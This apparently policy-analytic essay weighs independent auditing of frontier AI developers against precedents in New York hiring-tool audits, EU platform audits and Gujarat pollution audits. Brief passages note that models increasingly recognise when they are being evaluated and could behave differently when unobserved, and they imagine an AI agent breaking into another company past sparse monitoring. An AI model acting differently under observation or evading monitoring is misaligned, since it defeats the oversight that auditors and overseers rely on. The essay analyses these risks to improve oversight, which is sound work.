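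*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting professor Michael Power, describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors can't inspect everything a large organisation does, so they inspect its internal controls, and the organisation rearranges its work to leave records they can check. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", which give people comfort but reveal little about whether, say, a hospital treats its patients well. He observed that when an audit misses a scandal, people tend to call for more auditing.

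Power's account suggests that AI auditors will drift from testing models towards checking companies' paperwork. Evidence that auditors often test models themselves and sometimes refuse to approve them would count against this account. Some outside tests are clearly more than ritual. CAISI's red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent, for example, produced a working attack. Power's observation about scandals is harder to test, because more auditing is sometimes the right response to a failure. The break-in at Hugging Face increased demand for embedded evaluators, who may well notice things that an occasional visitor would miss.

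### What early outside testing amounted to

In 2023, red-teaming was the favourite answer to questions about AI safety, and President Biden's October executive order on AI relied on it heavily. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues asked whether it was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", a term for measures that look protective but do little. They compared published accounts of industry red-teaming exercises and surveyed the research literature.

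Feffer and colleagues found that people used the term "red-teaming" for very different activities. Exercises differed in what the testers attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the company did with the results, and their purpose was often vague. There was no agreement on how much to publish, so outsiders often could not tell a thorough exercise from a token one. The researchers concluded that offering red-teaming as a solution to every risk came close to security theater. However, they worked mainly from public descriptions and accepted that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private.

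The public can now learn more about the conditions of some outside evaluations. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, has a list of questions about working conditions, and NPR describes what SecureBio disclosed under it about OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before release. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit, then got only four. SecureBio noted in its disclosure that, according to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In 2024 the public would probably have learned only that SecureBio had tested the model. The terms evaluators work under have improved less than disclosure has. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency was still "quite poor overall", and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that companies could almost dictate terms to evaluators.

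An evaluator with a good name can also lend a company more credibility than either intended. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR was then part of, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and the team also worked with Anthropic on Claude. Some people came to think of METR as an auditor, so METR said in a statement on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide "meaningful oversight".

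METR gave three reasons. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model. And it did not have enough access for a proper evaluation. The testers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on a particular task), and they never had the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems.

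OpenAI had published those limits on access in its own report on GPT-4. It had also written that the testers would need to examine the final version before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities. The misunderstanding arose even though OpenAI had disclosed the main weakness and METR had not claimed to be an auditor. Far more people hear that a respected group tested a model than read the caveats in a long technical report. It would probably have helped more if the evaluator had briefly stated, at the top of the report, what its work could and could not establish.

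### The EU Code, draft by draft

The EU Code shows that a vague clause can also become more precise. The starting point was recital 114, in the explanatory introduction to the AI Act. It says that providers of the most powerful models should test them "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A company could follow that advice with internal testing alone.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, would have required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. But the clause did not specify how much testing was sufficient or which evaluators were appropriate. The Decoder also asked who would be capable of the work, and whether the AI Office itself had the expertise.

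*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which was open for written comments until 30 March, has separate measures on outside assessment before and after a model goes on the market. It also covers evaluators' qualifications and their access to the inner workings of models.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned document in the German parliament's lobby register, argued throughout for lighter duties on model providers. It proposed making outside assessment optional, and encouraging it only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and the provider could find qualified assessors. It also asked for flexibility on evaluators' qualifications, since nobody had yet developed standards for judging them. In place of the emphasis on deep access, it suggested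 that outsiders could contribute to a company's internal tests or take part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws.

The condition about expertise would have exempted the companies that matter most. The largest developers employ many of the world's best specialists in testing their own models, so they could nearly always say they already had the expertise they needed. Under this condition, outsiders are needed only for their skills, even though they are also freer to disagree.

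Two policy researchers, Soder and Oueslati (2025), made the opposing case in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They wrote that relying on internal assessment was like letting providers write their own tests and then grade themselves. This matters more for AI than for many products, they argued, because testers have so much discretion over methods. They pointed out that EU law requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They also argued that a small European business that builds on a large developer's model has no power to demand proof of safety, whereas a car manufacturer can insist that its suppliers get certified. Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

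The Centre for European Policy, a think tank based in Germany, was more pessimistic about the Code. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that the influence of big American companies could turn it into a document that "merely legitimizes existing practices", which is close to what Edelman's theory predicts.

The final Code was firmer than that. Outside assessment is the default, and the Code's example of an adequate search for an evaluator lasts four weeks, as Soder and Oueslati had proposed. Providers also got some of the terms proposed in the unsigned paper. The exemption for "similarly safe" models resembles the paper's condition about additional risks, and a doctorate is only one of several ways for a testing team to qualify. But a developer can't avoid outside testing by citing its own staff's skill. On this clause, public drafting produced more precise wording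 despite industry's objections, which is some evidence that companies don't always get to define their own rules. The meaning of independence is less settled, since the AI Office is still working out how to score it.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 has had no such drafting process. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

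The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main provisions. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team make sure they work. It will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who carries out "independent assessments". An "independent committee" of its board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

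The word "independent" appears three times in these provisions, but the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules. The accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The accord leaves standards to future meetings of the companies.

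The scope of the assessment is a less obvious weakness. The outside expert has to judge whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate. If a developer plans to review 1% of the actions its AI agents take, an auditor who confirms that it does so has done everything the accord requires, even if 1% is far too little to catch an agent that breaks into another company. This is the kind of audit Power described, a check on the organisation's system for checking itself. It still has some value, because it would expose a company that had promised to review 1% and reviewed nothing.

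Within a day or so, before any auditing had taken place, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, in a post that The Western Journal reproduces.

In December the White House announced dates for the companies, which will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That phrase leaves out the word "independent". The omission may only be an abbreviation, since the accord itself still stands, but a company that hired a close business partner could now say that it had met the deadline as published. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

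The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies are due to hire an auditor a month before their 31 January 2027 deadline for putting minimum internal standards for their controls in place. An auditor hired in December may have to wait for the company to write the criteria for the audit, or may help write them and later report on its own work.

A company can still use the accord for serious scrutiny. OpenAI's November agreements, for example, bring in people who know how to test models. But another signatory could keep the same promise by having a general consulting firm interview a few managers. The deadlines are the same for all six companies, including Nvidia, whose main business is chips. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this uniformity, although joint agreements tend to have common deadlines anyway.

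The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so after a few years of voluntary audits, it will be tempted to copy whatever the companies have been doing. That would be a good test of Edelman's theory.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House lunch, President Macron of France hosted the signing of an international declaration usually called the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

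Developers promise to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Because of the last condition, the promise adds little to what developers already do. A developer that gives evaluators four days can keep doing so, and one that has never let an evaluator in can claim to be following its existing practice. The word "support" is also weak, since a company could meet it by giving evaluators free access to a model that is already on sale.

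Another commitment in the declaration is firmer because it omits "where appropriate". All signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But this depends on authorities having such standards, and the clause doesn't define independence either. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. This could be the most useful promise in the document, because readers would see what evaluators found, not just that someone had consulted them. Its usefulness will depend largely on who decides which findings are sensitive.

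Macron left out the qualifications when he posted, on the day of the signing, that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models' risks. Anyone who read only his post would expect much more than developers had promised. He could fairly answer that some signatories might have refused stricter wording, and that governments can build on a weak text signed by OpenAI and Anthropic.

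### The case for loose wording

A good argument for loose requirements in a young field is that when nobody knows which tests work, a detailed rule makes everyone use the ones that looked best when the rule was written. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that they are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. OpenAI's Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe they are unobserved. If a 2024 law had prescribed a fixed set of test questions, evaluators might now have to spend their few days on a test that models can recognise.

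Strict criteria can also shut out capable people. The unsigned paper on the EU Code objected that early norms would favour one type of assessor before anyone had evidence that this type was better. Requiring a degree, for example, could exclude a gifted hacker. Requiring years of experience with frontier models would be worse. Most people with that experience got it by working for a developer, so a rule meant to guarantee competence could leave evaluators less independent.

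Vague rules also do little for new evaluators, because a company that can choose anyone will often choose an evaluator it already knows. Soder and Oueslati argue that a firm requirement helps newcomers by guaranteeing a market for their work.

The argument from immaturity applies to rules that fix a test or a credential. It hardly applies to rules requiring a company to tell a regulator why it did not use outside experts, or allowing evaluators to publish how many days they had. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra, for example, did not lock in a method or exclude anyone.

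Edelman's work shows that organisations can easily satisfy procedural rules on paper. For example, a developer could meet a 20-day minimum for access by giving an evaluator 20 days with a version of the model that refuses every question that matters to the assessment. A rule about results would be harder to satisfy this way, but nobody can yet say what results a good evaluation of a new model should produce.

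## Required audits in practice: hiring tools in New York and online platforms in the EU

Audits of frontier AI developers are too new to have much of a record, but two laws have required independent audits of algorithms since 2023. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. Unlike the White House accord and the Paris Call, both laws define independence, so their results give some idea of how much a definition achieves.

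### New York's bias audit

An employer in New York City may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The details are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An independent auditor has to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything in the audit, and the rule excludes three groups:

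1. anyone who is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
2. anyone who has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit;
3. anyone who has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

It makes sense to include the vendor, which may have more to lose than the employer if its product turns out to be biased. But the second and third tests apply only during the audit, so someone could leave a vendor and audit one of its products days later, as long as they had never worked on that product. The rule also sets no specific limit on auditors selling other services to the same client.

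The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants the tool moves forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get its impact ratio. In the department's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

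American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer whose tool gets a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Only one ratio in the department's main example falls below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for small groups are so unstable. Native American women make up 0.7%, so the auditor could omit the only worrying ratio in the table, but would have to explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

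### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same software. One gives the software's score 60% of the weight in choosing candidates, and the other gives 40% to the score and 40% to a recruiter's opinion. Only the first company needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether it needs one and does not have to report that decision to anyone.

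In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

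The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a company is breaking a rule or is exempt from it. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell students, so the results may not hold for jobs such as warehouse or restaurant work.

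The audits that employers did post were mostly favorable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then had not posted the results. Employers have a reason to withhold them, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue, while the maximum fine for a year of violations is about $547,500 by the researchers' calculation. One employer in the study took down a report that had shown two ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

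### What auditors did with their discretion

The people carrying out these audits disagreed about what made an auditor independent. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold advice on fixing the problems an audit might find, while others thought this was incompatible with auditing. Two interviewees pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. One auditor defended close ties, saying that clients needed help with their data before anyone could audit it properly.

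The researchers also heard that some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. The final rule clearly excludes this, because it bars auditors who have an employment relationship with the employer. A stricter definition would not have stopped these employers, because they were already ignoring the existing one.

Access to data was another difficulty. The law puts duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data and may not want to share it. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick the rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", though nobody admitted to doing so. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

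*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the published audits, shows what this freedom led to. It covers all the audits that could be found between July 2023 and early November 2024, 116 in total, by 11 auditors. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, often pooled from several employers, so readers could not tell how the tool performed at the company that posted the audit. Another 16% used "test data", which the rule allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those scores reveal nothing about the hiring tool, which makes this a clear example of a performative audit.

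In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every unflattering result. But 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and those gaps can change the result substantially. The department's example leaves out 250 people for this reason. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected them, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

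Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" despite lacking demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

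### The Comptroller's review

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, which was unlikely to work well. A rejected candidate usually can't tell whether software played a part in the decision, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found problems in how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies' compliance. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) reports that the department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17. Langley's page was published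 by a vendor that benefits when employers worry about enforcement.

If those figures are right, someone more persistent could have found many more violations under the existing law, using the same public information. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI, sells these audits.

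### The EU's rules for auditing platforms

The Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms many duties, such as explaining how they recommend content and reducing "systemic risks" to minors and fundamental rights. Each platform must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the rule, Article 37. The auditor must have no conflicts of interest with the platform, and three conditions in particular apply:

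- It has not sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and promises not to in the 12 months after it.
- It has not audited the platform under the Act for more than 10 consecutive years.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the audits should work. It counts a broad range of services as "related", including training, software development and even a one-off test of how well a platform removes illegal content. It does not exclude the firm that audits the platform's financial accounts. A large accounting firm can therefore assess a platform that is also a valuable client, provided the other work has nothing to do with the Act.

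| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays the auditor? | Usually the employer | The platform |
| May the auditor sell the client other services? | No specific limit | No related services for 12 months before and after |
| How long may the same auditor stay? | No limit | 10 consecutive years |
| Who checks the auditor's independence before the audit? | The rule names nobody | The platform |
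| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer | The Commission names the platforms |
| What counts as a good result? | The law sets no standard | Compliance with the Act |

European auditors also have far better access than most AI evaluators. A platform must let them see all the data they need, question staff and enter the premises, and it may not influence their methods. The audit report includes their contract as an annex, although the platform can keep confidential parts out of the public version. FTI Consulting (2024) spent more than five months on X's first audit, from 17 March to 26 August 2024, while SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra.

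### Negative opinions for nearly everyone

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms did most of the first DSA audits. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the auditors of eight social media platforms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. Tech Policy Press reports that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms. Wikipedia's auditor was Holistic AI, a smaller company that also produced a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick and colleagues' study.

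Despite these ties, the auditors gave most of their clients negative reports. *From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024) found that 18 of 19 services received negative reports in 2024. The exception was Wikipedia (Compact, 2026). In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 services received negative opinions, Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. KPMG discusses Facebook and Instagram separately from this count.

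These results sound harsher than they are. An auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative one makes the whole opinion negative. Most conclusions were favourable, and KPMG (2026) calculates that the share of negative ones fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. If each conclusion independently had a 6% chance of being negative, a platform with 50 conclusions would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. A platform also loses little by getting the same opinion as almost all its competitors. The separate conclusions are more informative than the overall opinion, but few users will read them.

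The audits show that auditors can criticize the companies that choose and pay them. It is harder to say how much more criticism an auditor paid another way would have made, since no platform had one for comparison.

### Platforms measured by their own benchmarks

Auditing a platform requires turning the Act's general language into specific criteria. Under the delegated regulation, the auditor bases these criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies and uses to monitor its own compliance. If the duty is to deal with users' complaints promptly, for example, one platform might set itself a limit of two days and another three weeks, and both could pass. An auditor who thinks three weeks is too long can comment on the benchmark, but if the platform otherwise complies, the conclusion is still "positive with comments".

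This did happen to some extent. Deloitte, itself an auditor under the Act, found that platforms had interpreted terms differently and that some benchmarks varied significantly as a result. It also found that an average of 109 obligations per service were outside the scope of the first audits. Many were presumably irrelevant, such as rules for online shops when the service is a search engine, but the company also has a say in which obligations apply. The audit report that Google (2024) published for YouTube includes management's own list of which provisions it had complied with and which did not apply. This is better than New York's system because the auditor, the Commission and the public can all see and dispute the list.

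There is a reasonable case for starting from the platform's own benchmarks, because the Act was new, there were no agreed standards, and a platform knows best what it measures. For systemic risks, the Act also requires auditors to go beyond those benchmarks and judge whether the platform identified its risks properly and whether its countermeasures are effective.

But auditors can largely decide how deeply they look into this. They must always examine the platform's internal controls. They have to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider testing necessary, so a trusting auditor can do less. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared how auditors had checked compliance with three of the Act's provisions on algorithms in four first-round reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth. Four reports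 are a small sample, but the DSA Observatory reached a similar view after reading most of the first-round reports, which it called repetitive and in many ways "not very ambitious".

Tech Policy Press gives the example of EY's audit of Facebook, which described the internal processes by which Facebook avoided showing people advertisements based on their religion or ethnicity. An auditor could also have created test accounts with known religions and watched which advertisements appeared. That would have taken more work, but it could have revealed a failure that Facebook's processes had missed.

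### The auditor that X replaced

One way to judge an audit is to compare it with what a regulator finds at the same company. This is difficult here because some auditors were reluctant to give conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. KPMG notes that the investigations limited the overall conclusions in the second round. One argument for this caution is that an auditor's verdict could interfere with a legal case or contradict the regulator. But the caution leaves the public without an auditor's opinion on the matters that worried the Commission most.

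In its first audit of X, FTI Consulting gave negative opinions in areas under active investigation, including the management of systemic risks, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through their industry coalition. The overlap suggests that an auditor with good access could reach a view on the same problems without waiting for the regulator. It doesn't prove FTI right, because an investigation is not a finding that a company broke the law.

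X then hired a different auditor for the second round. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by December 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Article 37 would have allowed X to drop FTI for being too critical, but X may have had other reasons, such as cost, and a single case can't show its motive. The rotation rule limits how long a platform may keep an auditor, which helps prevent the two from becoming too close, but it doesn't protect an auditor the platform wants to replace.

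### What stricter independence would have fixed

If New York had adopted the EU's independence rules in 2023, auditors could not have sold related advice to the companies they audited, and some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed would have had to choose between selling audits and selling advice. Their audits might have become more sceptical, especially where they had to decide which data to use, and this is the part of New York's trouble that came from weak independence.

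Most of the other problems would have remained even with independent auditors. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its software never hires an auditor, so the auditor's independence is irrelevant. Honest auditors would still have lacked data on the race and sex of many applicants, and employers could still have withheld bad results with little fear of a fine. Even a perfect audit would not have required anyone to stop using a biased tool. The in-house audits and the random data are harder to classify. The in-house audits broke the existing definition, so they were a failure of enforcement. The random data could have come from eagerness to please or from incompetence, but a rule against made-up scores would have prevented it in either case.

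In the EU, X was free to replace its auditor, FTI. This is a weakness in independence that the list of forbidden ties does not address, because the list does not cover who selects the auditor. The platforms' influence over benchmarks is a problem of scope. Auditors with no ties to the platforms would still have had to start from the same benchmarks, though they might have criticized them more sharply and run more of their own tests.

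The Illinois AI law avoids only some of these mistakes. Because the law uses a revenue threshold, a large frontier developer can't declare itself exempt the way a New York employer can. But its auditors will work from developers' own plans, much as European auditors start from a platform's benchmarks. New York could easily have borrowed an idea from the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to send the AI Office their reasons for skipping outside testing. The city could have required each employer that used hiring software to submit a one-page statement explaining why the law did or did not apply, and used those statements to decide which employers to check.

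## How being chosen and paid by the audited company changes findings

New York's employers and Europe's platforms mostly choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. No platform had an auditor hired another way, so its effect on platform audits can't be measured by comparison. Researchers have compared ways of hiring auditors and experts in other fields, including factory pollution in India, town budgets in Italy and expert evidence in American courts. They found that some auditors knowingly report what the client wants, while other experts come to sincerely believe the conclusions the client wants.

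### What an honest report can cost the auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a company that pays it 100,000 a year and would normally keep it for five more years. If the auditor reports the problem, there is a 60% chance that the company will replace it straight away. If the auditor gives a false assurance that all is well, it keeps the client, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out and that it will have to pay a penalty of 500,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

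The future fees come to 500,000, so an honest report costs the auditor 0.6 × 500,000 = 300,000 on average, while the false assurance costs 0.1 × 500,000 = 50,000. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore hide the problem. It would report it only if the chance of losing the client were below 10%.

Random assignment and frequent re-checks are two ways to reverse this choice. With random assignment, an outside body picks the auditor by lot, so the auditor's findings don't affect its future work. With frequent re-checks, a second team repeats part of the auditor's work, which makes a false report more likely to be discovered.

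| Arrangement | Average cost of an honest report | Average cost of a false assurance | Which pays better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses the auditor, 10% chance of discovery | 300,000 | 50,000 | False assurance |
| Random assignment, 10% chance of discovery | 0 | 50,000 | Honest report |
| Company chooses, re-checks raise the chance to 20% | 300,000 | 100,000 | False assurance |
| Company chooses, re-checks raise the chance to 70% | 300,000 | 350,000 | Honest report |

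Re-checks have to be very frequent to work by themselves. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 million, and a small auditor might go bankrupt before paying it.

A randomly assigned auditor has no reason to flatter the company, but it may still want to save itself work. If proper tests cost 70,000 more than making up the results, an average penalty of 50,000 isn't enough to make the auditor do them. Doubling the chance of discovery to 20% would be enough, because it would raise the average penalty to 100,000. Random assignment combined with modest re-checks can therefore work where neither would be enough alone.

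### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors needed certification, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

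Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half at random to follow new rules, and the others continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
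2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

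Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but in the re-checks 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Faulty instruments would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

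Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement probably didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme. But some false reporting continued. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

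About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. Accurate reports made plants reduce pollution where the reports were likely to lead to serious penalties.

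The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the lower pollution at $7,300.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test random assignment, the pooled payment, the re-checks and the accuracy bonus separately. They tested all four together, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from each.

Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at one of their ordinary plants also reported more accurately at other ordinary plants. However, the researchers randomised neither the timing of the bonus nor the order of these re-checks, so something else might explain the changes.

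The researchers also have a theoretical reason to think the parts depended on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still make up readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little couldn't afford to take the measurements.

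Italy provides some evidence on random assignment without the rest of the Gujarat reform. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which each town began to use when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched with towns still waiting. After the switch, budget surpluses rose by 8% and spending on debt repayments by 9%. The towns collected more property tax and did not cut spending.

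The draw also changed who the auditors were. Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. Both figures fell to about 1%, and many new auditors joined the pool. The improvement could have come from new people or weaker local ties, as well as from auditors no longer having any prospect of reappointment. Vannutelli found suggestive evidence that reappointment mattered. The reform had larger effects in towns where the previous auditor was in a first term and could still hope for a second.

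This evidence is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat because the study measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of auditors' reports. Italian auditors also advise towns during the year, so their advice may have improved the budgets. In 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee, which suggests that mayors valued having that choice.

### Experts who come to agree with their client

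An auditor who makes up a pollution reading knows it is false, but bias is harder to recognise when an expert has to make a judgement.

American courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and the prosecution and defence may each hire their own. The two experts may disagree because lawyers choose people who already lean their way, or because being hired by one side changes how an expert reads the evidence. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files, but deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the deception was meant to get around lawyers' habit of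 picking sympathetic experts.

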